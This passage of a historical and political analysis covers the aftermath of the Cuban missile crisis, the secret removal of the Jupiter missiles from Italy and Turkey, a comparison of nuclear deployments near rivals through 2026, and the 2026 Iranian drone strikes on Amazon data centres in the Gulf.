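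Khrushchev gave in on the Il-28 bombers. On 11 November he sent Mikoyan a long cable of arguments to use on Castro, chiefly that Moscow could get a formal American promise not to invade by giving them up. Castro accepted the decision, but he refused to see Mikoyan for two days and ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American planes. When Mikoyan later told him that the Il-28s were outdated and best used as targets, Castro asked, "And why did you send them to us?"

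Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers. Cuba never got the formal promise, because Kennedy had made it conditional on United Nations arrangements that Castro would not accept.

### The decision to take the tactical weapons home

On 20 November Castro also instructed Carlos Lechuga, his representative at the United Nations, to mention in the negotiations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. This alarmed Mikoyan, because he believed the Americans did not know about the warheads. He had also begun to doubt that Moscow could control Castro. Just after midnight on 22 November, he cabled the Presidium to propose taking all the warheads home. He suggested telling the Cubans, falsely, that an unpublished Soviet law banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. The Presidium approved the proposal that morning,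 before Mikoyan told Castro, although HuffPost's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ended 50 years ago this month* (2012) describes the decision as Mikoyan's own.

The meeting with Castro and other Cuban leaders lasted four hours. Castro argued that the Americans did not know about the weapons, that Kennedy and Khrushchev's agreement did not cover them, and that Cuba could hide them in caves. He thought Cuba was worse off than before the crisis. Mikoyan cited the invented law, and Castro asked when Moscow would repeal it. Soviet troops began moving the warheads to Mariel on 25 November. The *Arkhangelsk* sailed with them on 1 December and reached Severomorsk, in northern Russia, on 20 December.

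The National Security Archive believes that Cuba would have kept the remaining weapons if it had been more obedient. That is plausible, since Mikoyan was still promising on 13 November to hand them over to the Cubans. But Khrushchev had given up the bombers within days of Mikoyan's assurance that there would be no more concessions, so he might have broken this promise too.

Historians disagree about how much Washington knew about the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba. The National Security Archive writes that American intelligence had no idea what the *Arkhangelsk* was carrying. Coleman argues that Kennedy's government knowingly accepted the risk that there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. On 17 November McCone warned Kennedy that at least four kinds of short-range missile were still in Cuba, some able to carry nuclear warheads. Both accounts can be right, because officials could suspect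 that the launchers had nuclear warheads without knowing that 98 had arrived. Not knowing the number may have made it easier for them to reach a settlement. Garthoff, the State Department specialist, later said that if Washington had known of about a hundred such warheads, it could hardly have verified that all of them had gone.

Thousands of Soviet troops also stayed in Cuba. In February 1963 Kennedy told his journalist friend Ben Bradlee that the 17,000 there looked different "when you knew there were 27,000 U.S. troops stationed in Turkey". Nash adds that Kennedy warned Bradlee not to repeat this, because it was politically unwise to understand Khrushchev's problems that way.

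### "Modernisation" and Italy's quick agreement

Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months. To keep this promise without revealing it, the United States told its allies that it was modernising NATO's nuclear forces by replacing the Jupiters with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean.

The Polaris missiles were harder to destroy than the Jupiters and, according to figures the Joint Chiefs used, 27 per cent more reliable and 25 per cent more accurate, though their warheads were less powerful. Three submarines would carry 48 missiles, compared with 45 Jupiters in Turkey and Italy, but not all three would always be on patrol. Norstad, who was about to leave his NATO command, objected that the replacement would cover fewer targets and lose the Jupiters' psychological effect.

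Robert Kennedy's promise had not mentioned Italy. The National Security Archive (2023) explains that Washington removed the Italian missiles as well to make the trade over Turkey less conspicuous. It would also have been hard to call the Jupiters obsolete in one country and keep them in the other. During the crisis, McNamara had also thought that Italy's agreement would put pressure on Turkey.

Italy was already willing to exchange the Jupiters for something newer. Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) describes how the prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, depended on the support of the Socialist Party, which firmly opposed nuclear deployments. Fanfani reached an understanding with Kennedy in Washington in mid-January 1963. As part of it, the United States would replace Italy's short-range Corporal missiles with newer Sergeants.

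Some Italians worried that their country would lose status. Giulio Andreotti, the defence minister, called the withdrawal a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear deterrence. The navy had fitted four launch tubes to the cruiser *Garibaldi* and hoped to get Polaris missiles for it. Kennedy hinted that this might be possible, against the advice in his briefing papers, but Fanfani did not pursue it.

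The Italians also suspected a deal. Fanfani asked about one, and Kennedy and McNamara both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and reported that "almost everyone" he had spoken to believed in a Soviet-American agreement. Some of them pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting the withdrawal.

### Why the Turkish general staff resisted

Feridun Erkin, the Turkish foreign minister, agreed to the exchange in principle in January. He told the newspaper *Milliyet* that the Jupiter bases would be "dismantled", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Airgram from the American Embassy Ankara to the Department of State* (1963). But he admitted to Raymond Hare, the American ambassador, that the final word belonged to the military, which had overthrown a government less than three years earlier.

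Turkish officers considered Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean a poor substitute for missiles on Turkish soil. Erkin said Turks felt that Polaris had a "remoteness which lessens its appeal". İlhami Sancar, the defence minister, asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, nuclear weapons for Turkey's F-100 aircraft before the Jupiters left, and a third squadron of F-104s, a newer fighter-bomber. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, İnönü insisted that these were "needs and desires" rather than conditions. Washington refused to allow Turkish crews. The electronic locks that Kennedy required on nuclear weapons had also delayed the weapons meant for Turkey.

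Erkin told Hare that Sancar was being difficult because of a general unease in Turkey that "things may be happening" that affected the country without its knowledge. That suspicion was correct, but Hare had no way of knowing it because he was not among the nine officials who knew of the deal.

The Turkish generals worried mainly about money. Washington was planning to cut foreign aid, which would reduce Turkey's military share to $120 million. State Department officials warned that the Turkish military would see this as a "sudden and catastrophic decline" and might delay the removal of the missiles. McNamara sent General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military aid programme, to Ankara from 10 to 13 March. While Wood was travelling, the State Department authorised him to discuss up to $150 million in equipment for the following year, as long as he did not mention dollar figures. An official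 who accompanied him reported that the Turkish military would not stall.

Turkey received four things in exchange for the Jupiters:

- **Polaris patrols:** The first submarine took up its station by 30 March and the second by 12 April. Turkish officers at NATO's European headquarters would help to choose targets, but Turkey had no share in launching the missiles, as it had under the dual key agreement for the Jupiters.
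- **A submarine visit:** The USS *Sam Houston* called at Izmir, near the Jupiter base, on 14 April. The US Navy had objected to the port for technical reasons, but the Turks wanted it. One headline read "Submarine Which Scares Soviets Is In Izmir".
- **F-104 aircraft:** The Pentagon planned to deliver fourteen in April, earlier than scheduled. According to Nash, the extra aircraft for Turkey meant a six-month delay for Taiwan. It is unclear whether Turkey got its third squadron.
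- **Restored military aid:** Wood's limit of $150 million was a quarter more than the planned $120 million.

The withdrawal also technically needed the approval of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. White House briefing papers recommended speaking of the council's "endorsement" instead, to avoid a debate. The council met in late February and concluded that the decision was already an accomplished fact, so there was nothing to approve.

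### Operations Pot Pie I and II

The US Air Force began dismantling the Italian missiles on 1 April 1963, in an operation named Pot Pie I, and had taken them all down by 23 April. It began dismantling the Turkish missiles on 15 April, in Pot Pie II. On 25 April McNamara wrote to Kennedy that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" and that the last warhead would leave that Saturday, which was exactly six months after Robert Kennedy had made his promise.

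Under the Air Force's plan, the warheads and guidance systems went back to the United States, and the crews had to make the rest of each missile "unidentifiable". McNamara's office also wanted them to salvage as much as possible. The Air Force and NASA had no use for more old missiles as space rockets, and the reusable equipment was worth only $14 million. Some of the Italian equipment went to Italy's San Marco space programme. A former member of the Italian missile brigade remembered that the men destroyed what they had trained on "almost with anger and a certain sadism".

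Khrushchev had let the Americans photograph his missiles at sea, but Washington wanted as few pictures of the Jupiters as possible. On 30 March the State Department told its embassies in Rome and Ankara to avoid a "fallacious comparison" with Cuba and not to help journalists photograph the removal. It also advised against stopping journalists from photographing trucks on the road, since too much secrecy would have made people curious.

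The men who ran the withdrawal did not know why it was happening. McNamara put John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, in charge and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you". McNaughton later said the operation had nothing to do with the crisis. Air Force leaders were less trusting. They still valued the Jupiters and were angry to lose them so soon after completing the sites. LeMay hinted to Congress at reasons other than modernisation, and the general who had negotiated the Italian deployment later complained about "that Cuban deal", as Nash recounts. Rusk and McNamara assured Congress there had been no deal, but some senators did not believe them.

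### What Castro and İnönü found out

Castro learned of the trade in the spring of 1963, when he visited the Soviet Union. In 1992 he recalled that Khrushchev had been reading a document aloud to him and had accidentally included a passage about the missiles in Turkey, which Castro asked him to read again. Castro thought that if Moscow had been defending Cuba, it would have asked for the naval base at Guantánamo or an end to the embargo, since the missiles in Turkey had nothing to do with Cuba's safety. Herbert Marchant, the British ambassador in Havana, had written in November 1962 that Cuba had discovered it was "only the prize money" in the contest. He also correctly predicted that Castro's government would survive and get more Soviet aid (the National Security Archive has published his report).

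The truth came out more slowly in Turkey. Criss describes a mid-1960s rumour of a trade, probably started by the Soviet embassy in Ankara, which the Turkish left believed and the conservative establishment denied. In January 1970 İnönü, by then out of office, told parliament that the Americans had said they were removing the Jupiters because the missiles were outdated, but that Turkey had later learned of a deal with the Soviet Union. He concluded that Turkey should not let the Americans drag it into a crisis it did not want. How Turkish officials discovered the deal is still unclear.

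The rumour did more damage because of a letter President Lyndon Johnson sent İnönü in 1964, when Turkey was considering military action in Cyprus. Johnson warned him that if this provoked a Soviet attack, NATO might not be obliged to defend Turkey. Critics on the left could now cite two occasions when Washington seemed to have put its own interests before Turkey's safety. They argued that American bases made the country a target without guaranteeing its defence. By 1970 the Turkish government had ended the 1954 agreement on American military facilities, and it later made the use of NATO bases subject to its own decisions. Criss treats the trade as one of several causes of this distrust. The Cyprus letter was probably a stronger cause, because Johnson had put the warning in writing.

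### A bargain over other countries' territory

Criss argues that a country that hosts a superpower's nuclear weapons will become "the subject of negotiation". In a serious crisis, the superpowers can either fight a nuclear war or bargain and withdraw. They will prefer to bargain, and they will do it without consulting the host.

Neither Turkey nor Cuba had a say in the trade in October 1962. Both had some influence in the months that followed, though neither was able to keep the missiles. Castro kept inspectors out of Cuba, and the Turkish generals helped reverse a cut in American aid. Washington could not easily resist the generals because it had a deadline that it could not explain.

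Criss thinks Kennedy could have confided in İnönü between 22 and 26 October instead of excluding Turkey, and that İnönü, an experienced diplomat, might have offered to give up the Jupiters for the sake of peace. Criss also expects that the Turkish military would have welcomed the chance to improve its reputation after the 1960 coup and the executions that followed. The generals' resistance in 1963, when they had months to consider the matter and were being offered compensation, makes that doubtful.

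Nash also criticizes how Kennedy treated his allies. Bundy called the withdrawal "a very tidy job", but Nash objects that the United States had traded away part of its allies' security for its own. He accepts that this may have been a small sacrifice to avoid a world war. The withdrawal also freed more than two thousand skilled Turkish technicians for other work.

Nash also calls the trade the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War, because both sides dismantled some working nuclear missiles under it. The trade was secret and unwritten, and the two governments didn't agree to dismantle any more missiles for nearly ten years, until the SALT I agreement of 1972. His claim is true of the missile sites but less so of the arsenals, because both countries gave up exposed missiles near the other's territory without losing much of their ability to destroy each other. The Soviet Union took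 its R-12s home, where it had hundreds of similar missiles, and the United States scrapped the Jupiters but sent Polaris submarines in their place.

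## Why some missile deployments near a rival caused crises and others did not

The R-12 missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war within two weeks of being discovered, while the Jupiters in Turkey were ready for about seventeen months without doing so on their own. Both were exposed nuclear missiles in a smaller friendly state, roughly 2,000 km from the rival's capital. Other governments have placed strategic weapons near a rival before and since, and those cases help rule out some explanations for the difference.

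A crisis here means a confrontation in which both sides prepare their forces to fight and their leaders think war may be days away. Each of five possible causes predicts something different:

- Nearness alone: any strategic weapons within a short flight of a rival's main cities should produce a crisis.
- A sudden shift in the balance: the more a deployment adds to one side's striking power, and the faster, the sharper the reaction should be.
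- Secrecy and deception: rivals should tolerate weapons they hear about in advance and react strongly to weapons they discover.
- Defiance of a public warning: the reaction should be strongest where a leader has already said he will not accept the weapons.
- The rival's ability to act locally: confrontations should happen where the rival can stop the deployment at a tolerable risk.

### Lebow's account of Cuba

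In a chapter of Nathan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (1992), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked why the missiles in Cuba caused a crisis at all. Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, who had both worked for Kennedy, had already described the missiles as an intolerable provocation that he had to reverse to protect the balance of power and NATO. Critics such as Bernstein and the journalist I. F. Stone had replied that Kennedy risked war needlessly, to win votes or look tough.

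Lebow thinks the critics were right about the importance of domestic politics. In the 1960 campaign, Kennedy had repeatedly asked why a Communist government had been allowed to take power 90 miles from Florida. After the Bay of Pigs, his opponents could ask him a similar question. John Kenneth Galbraith, his ambassador to India, later wrote that the administration's political needs "urged it to take almost any risk to get [the missiles] out". On 24 October, as Soviet ships approached the blockade line, Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. Lebow treats this exchange with some caution, because people who have just made a frightening decision tend to exaggerate how bad the alternatives were.

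But Lebow argues that Kennedy was trying to avoid a political loss, and rejects the charge that he went looking for a victory. When Kennedy warned Khrushchev in September against sending offensive missiles, he also signalled that he would tolerate the rest of the Soviet build-up, which many American voters opposed. Sorensen told a conference years later that the president had drawn the line "precisely where he thought the Soviets were not and would not be". Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known forty missiles were on the way, he might have drawn the line at a hundred, though Lebow doubts that voters would have let him do so.

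Lebow also thinks Kennedy worried too much about seeming weak. Soviet testimony suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles because he felt vulnerable, and that Kennedy's performance at Vienna or over Berlin had little influence on the decision. But once Kennedy had issued a public warning, his reputation was at stake. Accepting the missiles would have shown Khrushchev that Kennedy preferred a political disaster at home to a confrontation.

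Fyodor Burlatsky, who wrote speeches for Khrushchev, was almost certain that Kennedy could have avoided the crisis by privately confronting Gromyko with the evidence when they met on 18 October. The writer Ronald Steel suggested using the hot line between Washington and Moscow, but it did not exist until 1963. Lebow thinks Khrushchev would have stalled while his crews finished the sites, since he had already ignored the September warnings. Khrushchev also needed the danger of war to convince Castro and his own generals that he had no choice but to retreat, and Kennedy could hardly have given up the Jupiters without that danger.

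Lebow's explanation is that Kennedy had given a public warning and that backing down from it would have been too damaging for him. This fits what Kennedy said on the tapes, but it comes from a single case in which all the other proposed causes were also present.

### Turkey compared with Cuba

The Turkish case shows that nearness alone does not cause a crisis. A Jupiter in Turkey would have taken about as long to reach Moscow as an R-12 in Cuba to reach Washington, and the Soviet Union and then Russia tolerated American nuclear weapons in Turkey for sixty years. According to the National Security Archive, American nuclear bombs arrived in February 1959, before the Jupiters, and warheads for the Honest John, a rocket with a range of 12 miles, followed in May. Some 50 American nuclear weapons were still at Incirlik air base in 2019.

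The other four explanations fit this pair of cases. Fifteen Jupiters added little to an American force of thousands of weapons, while the Cuban deployment would have nearly doubled the number of missiles in the Soviet Union's first salvo. NATO announced its offer of missiles almost four years before the first Jupiter was ready, so Moscow had time to get used to the idea, while Kennedy had a week between seeing the photographs and speaking to the public. Soviet protests over Turkey hinted at countermeasures but never committed Khrushchev to a particular act.

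The comparison of local power is less obvious, because the Soviet army on Turkey's border was far stronger than Turkey's. But Khrushchev had no option between protest and war. He could not blockade the Jupiter base, because American ships supplied it through the Mediterranean, which NATO's navies dominated, and attacking it would have meant war with NATO. Around Cuba, the US Navy could turn back ships without necessarily killing anyone, and no public treaty obliged the Soviet Union to defend Cuba.

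These causes also influenced one another. Because Khrushchev hid the missiles, Kennedy could issue a warning in September that seemed to carry no risk. If Khrushchev had announced the deployment in May, there would have been no secret missiles to discover, and Kennedy would have had to decide what to say before he committed himself.

Treating Turkey as the case without a crisis is also a problem. Khrushchev could not stop the deployment there, but Lebow counts it among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. An open deployment may therefore help cause a crisis years later and somewhere else.

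### Six other deployments

The table adds six cases to Turkey and Cuba. The flight times are rough estimates based on distance and the type of missile.

| Deployment | Open or secret | Flight time | Prior warning | Rival's response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–63 | open | about 15 minutes to Moscow | general Soviet threats to host states | protests | Britain retired them |
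| R-5M missiles in East Germany, 1959 | secret | about 10 minutes to London | none | none in public | Moscow withdrew them within months |
| Jupiters in Turkey, 1961–63 | open, with details withheld | about 13 minutes to Moscow | protests, no specific threat | protests, later missiles in Cuba | secret trade |
| R-12 and R-14 missiles in Cuba, 1962 | secret | about 13 minutes to Washington | two public warnings | blockade, preparations for attack | Soviet withdrawal and secret trade |
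| Submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, 1970 | partly hidden | no shorter than from submarines already at sea | the 1962 settlement, unclear about submarines | private demand and a warning through the press | Moscow stopped work within weeks |
| Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, from 1983 | open | about 10 minutes for the Pershing II, over two hours for cruise missiles | repeated threats of countermeasures | left arms talks, deployed more missiles | treaty of 1987 |
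| Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, from 2023 | open, with locations withheld | about 11 minutes to Berlin for the Oreshnik | no specific threat | condemnation | continuing |
| Typhon launchers in the Philippines, from 2024 | open, at first as a temporary visit | about an hour to Hong Kong | threat of unspecified countermeasures | protests | continuing |

The Thor missiles are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a sudden shift in the balance causes a crisis. All sixty were in place in eastern England by the spring of 1960. The United States then had only a handful of ICBMs and had not yet sent a Polaris submarine on patrol, so the Thors made up most of the Western missiles that could reach Moscow. In missiles alone, their deployment was a bigger proportional change than the one Khrushchev attempted in Cuba. American bombers already carried far more weapons, which made the Thors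 matter less, but Soviet bombers also outnumbered the missiles in Cuba. Moscow protested and made threats, but no crisis followed. Britain announced in August 1962, before the Cuban crisis, that it would retire the Thors.

Secrecy did not always lead to a crisis either. Early in 1959 the Soviet Union secretly moved R-5M missiles to two sites north of Berlin. From there the missiles, which had a range of 1,200 km, could reach London, Paris and the Thor bases. West German intelligence had agents' reports of large rockets on the move, but no Western government made an issue of them, and the missiles left that August. Historians have suggested that Khrushchev wanted them gone before his American tour, or that he no longer needed them because the new R-12s could reach the same targets from Soviet territory. Even if NATO had been sure the missiles were there, it could have done little, since hundreds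 of thousands of Soviet troops surrounded them.

The best comparison with 1962 is Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. In September 1970 an American U-2 photographed a Soviet submarine tender there, with barges and new buildings on shore. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, took a football pitch at the site as a sign of Russians, because Cubans played baseball. As in 1962, Moscow was quietly preparing a base for strategic weapons in Cuba, the US Navy controlled the surrounding sea, and congressional elections were weeks away. On 25 September Kissinger warned Moscow through a press briefing and spoke privately to Dobrynin, who was still the Soviet ambassador. Within three weeks Moscow had reaffirmed the settlement of 1962 and denied that it was building a base.

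Nixon had more room than Kennedy to handle the matter quietly. He had not publicly warned against submarine bases beforehand, and the 1962 settlement did not clearly cover them. The base would also have changed less, since Soviet missile submarines already patrolled the Atlantic and it would only have let them stay near the American coast longer. But the two cases are not independent, because both governments remembered 1962. Moscow also gave way before Nixon had to decide whether to use the Navy.

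NATO's 1983 missile deployment was a much longer test of openness. In December 1979 the alliance announced that it would place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe unless arms talks made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union had four years to object and did so. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, its negotiators walked out of the talks. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had threatened a response that he could carry out without attacking anyone, and he announced new missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

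Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II as a threat even though NATO deployed it openly. The missile was fast and accurate, and they feared it could destroy their command posts before they could respond. The United States said the missile could not reach Moscow. In early November 1983, before the deployment began, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared a real attack. If their fear was serious, the 1983 deployment was more like the Cuban case than the table suggests, despite four years of notice.

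### Belarus and the Philippines in late 2026

In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, followed. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis et al., 2025) uses satellite photographs to identify the missile's likely base as a disused airfield near Krichev, and estimates its range with several warheads at about 3,500 km.

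Deploying missiles at the airfield in Belarus added very little to Russia's reach, because the airfield is only five kilometres from the Russian border and Russia could hit almost all the same targets from its own side. The deployment may tie Belarus more closely to Russia and worry NATO, but it is a poor test of how a rival responds to a real change in the military balance.

*Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said units of the Russian brigade that operates the Oreshnik missile were in Belarus. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky has urged NATO to treat the missiles there as a legitimate target, according to Charter 97's *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026). NATO has shown no sign of doing so. Striking them would mean attacking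 Russian forces on a Russian ally's territory for little military gain.

On 25 November, SB News' *Lukashenko on possible compromises during talks* reported that President Alexander Lukashenko had left open the withdrawal of Russia's nuclear-capable missiles from Belarus. The French magazine *Le Point* had asked him whether Russia might remove them if the West promised not to place missiles or nuclear weapons closer to Russia. "Anything is possible during negotiations," he answered. Such an exchange would resemble the one in 1962, except that the host state would have said publicly before any deal that it was possible.

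It was one answer to a journalist's question, though, and Russia controls the missiles. A week earlier, the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, had called the deployment a "forced measure" in response to militarisation in the European Union. He added that Belarus would never bargain with the West over its relations with Russia (Миронов, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*).

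The American Typhon launchers in the Philippines fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach southern China from northern Luzon but carry conventional warheads and fly at about the speed of an airliner. The US Army brought the first launcher to Luzon for exercises in April 2024 and left it there. *China insta a Filipinas a retirar el sistema de misiles Typhon* (Morales, 2024) reports that in December a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, demanded that the Philippines remove the launcher as it had publicly promised. In January 2025 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., offered to send the launcher back if China stopped claiming Philippine territory and harassing Filipino fishermen, but China did not accept.

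The deployment has grown since then. In February 2026 the United States announced plans to send more launchers (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*). That spring, American soldiers fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon launcher during a Philippine exercise (Chavez, 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). In June, CNN Indonesia's *Jaga-jaga Ancaman Negara Ini, AS Pasang Sistem Rudal Typhon di Jepang* (2026) reported that a Typhon would also go to a base in Japan. China's complaints continued in August, when People's Daily Online's *Unwelcome missile* (2026) republished a cartoon on the subject from the *Global Times*, another state newspaper.

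In 2019 a senior Chinese official warned that China would "not stand idly by" if the United States put intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and would take countermeasures. China also has a large navy and many missiles near the Philippines. But the official did not say what the countermeasures would be, so China could respond with protests without visibly breaking its word. The Philippines also has a public defence treaty with the United States, and stopping the deployment by force would have risked a war over a modest number of conventional missiles.

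### The statistical studies

Researchers have also studied foreign nuclear deployments as a group, but to answer a different question. For *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser used declassified documents and other historical sources to list every publicly known foreign nuclear deployment between 1945 and 2000, and found 23. They then compared how often other countries attacked states that hosted foreign nuclear weapons and states that did not.

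*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) compares two ways a government can make its promise to defend an ally believable. It can spend resources at the start, as it does when it ships weapons abroad, or it can make a public commitment that would be damaging to break. Using data from 1950 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sechser found that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed country reduced the chance of attack, and did so more than an ordinary alliance. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory made a statistically negligible difference.

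Khrushchev did the opposite in Cuba, where he sent the weapons and kept the treaty secret. The results support the position of the Cubans who wanted to publish the treaty. The results also help explain why the Jupiters in Turkey were safe from attack, since Turkey would have had NATO's protection even without them.

But a crisis between the two larger powers can occur without an attack on the host. Nobody invaded Cuba in October 1962, and the danger came from what might have happened next. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results therefore do not show that foreign deployments are unlikely to cause confrontations.

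The comparison also depends on where governments choose to send weapons. If they send them mainly to allies in danger, the weapons could be preventing attacks even though the hosts fare no better than other states. In a dissertation on American nuclear deployments, Sorg found that the aims of reassuring allies and projecting power explained the choice of hosts better than the aim of deterring attacks on them. That makes this bias in the comparison less likely but doesn't rule it out, because allies in danger may also be the ones that most need reassurance.

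*Being There*, a study of American military power since the Second World War, found that attacks on American allies were less likely when a larger share of the American military capability in the area was on the ally's own territory. Attacks were more likely when a larger share was nearby but outside the country. Both this result and Fuhrmann and Sechser's could be correct, despite their apparent conflict, because *Being There* counts military power of all kinds, and troops can fight an invader in ways that a nuclear bomb in a bunker cannot. Neither study measures how the rival reacts when the weapons arrive.

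Even a study designed to measure that would find little statistical evidence about what causes a confrontation on the scale of Cuba, because only one of the 23 deployments led to one.

### How far eight cases can go

The table has the same weakness, because any feature found only in Cuba would explain it perfectly. For example, Cuba was the only one of these hosts that had recently defeated an invasion organised by the rival, and the other seven cases do not rule this out as the decisive cause.

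The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. They show that nearness, a large proportional increase in missiles, secrecy or a defied warning can each occur without a crisis. They cannot show that any of these is unimportant, or how they combine. With so few cases, each judgement about whether one was a crisis also matters more. Classifying 1983 differently would considerably weaken the argument for openness.

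The strongest evidence about what caused the Cuban crisis comes from the records of Kennedy's decisions. They mainly support a combination of two causes. Kennedy had given a specific public warning that he felt bound to enforce, and the US Navy let him begin enforcing it without an attack. Secrecy increased the danger because Khrushchev was already deploying the missiles when Kennedy gave the warning, and Kennedy had only days to act after they were discovered. The change in the nuclear balance mattered to the Joint Chiefs, but Kennedy and McNamara gave it less weight.

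This explanation fits the other cases reasonably well. In East Germany, NATO had neither a public commitment nor a way to act. Moscow had no easy way to stop the deployments in Britain or Western Europe. At Cienfuegos, Nixon had the means to act but no earlier promise to keep. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the explanation came from the Cuban case and nobody had set out in advance how to score the others. The later governments had also studied Cuba, so NATO's long notice in 1979 and Moscow's quick retreat in 1970 may partly reflect what they learned from it.

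The list also leaves out deployments that governments considered but dropped because they feared the reaction. If leaders usually recognise and abandon the most provocative plans, the deployments that go ahead will be safer than the average plan, apart from an occasional misjudgement like Khrushchev's. The rate of one crisis in 23 would then make foreign deployments look less dangerous than they are.

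Records survive for a few abandoned plans, but they do not always show why the plans were dropped. Greece turned down the Jupiters after Soviet protests, and Norway and Denmark have refused nuclear weapons in peacetime since the late 1950s, partly to avoid provoking Moscow. In the late 1960s, NATO considered placing nuclear demolition charges in the mountains of eastern Turkey to block a Soviet advance, but the United States never deployed them. According to the National Security Archive, Dobrynin told an American official that the Turkish desk of the Soviet foreign ministry had wanted to protest but that the ministry had decided against it. The published documents discuss Turkey's hesitation and whether West Germany would accept such weapons, but they do not show whether fear of Moscow influenced the decision.

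## Attacks on American data centres in the Gulf in 2026

The closest recent parallel to these missile deployments is the placement of American-linked data centres in the Gulf. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. In April Iran threatened a far larger AI campus that an Emirati company was building with American partners outside Abu Dhabi. Like the Jupiters in Turkey, these sites were in smaller friendly states close to a hostile government.

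### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025 President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus". The figure refers to the electric power the campus would draw, which could equal as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with American firms. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

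The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. Officials from both countries said OpenAI would be the first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the whole campus.

Washington attached conditions to the UAE's access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced technology. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE had to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. G42 also had to phase out equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The UAE promised safeguards against the diversion of American technology, and the two governments reserved the campus's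 computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These terms gave Washington a say over who could use the machines, but much less control than it had kept over the Jupiters' warheads.

The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and about 250 km across the Gulf from the Iranian mainland. Its exact location was not public until Iran's armed forces released a map of it in April 2026. Two people familiar with the matter then confirmed the location to Reuters.

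### The strikes of 1 and 2 March

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as The Stack reported. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states that hosted American forces.

On Sunday an Amazon data centre in the UAE caught fire. Amazon Web Services, the division that rents out computing power and storage, at first said only that "objects" had struck the building at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and that the fire department had cut the power (quoted by 404 Media). That was about 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, but several accounts put the strikes before dawn, probably because someone misread the time zone.

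The trouble in Bahrain began the next day, 2 March. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status log, has the first entry at 05:56 UTC (08:56 in Bahrain). That evening, American time, Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible. They had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE, and another had hit close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

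Amazon divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres meant to take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because they relied on the other zones staying up. Amazon listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 more as affected, according to heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and taxi apps in the region stopped working properly.

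Amazon advised its customers to move their data to the United States, Europe or Asia. Some Gulf governments could not do so because their own laws required sensitive public data to stay in the country (Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*).

On 30 April Amazon said repairs would take several months. In mid-September one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by BenLurkin (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*.

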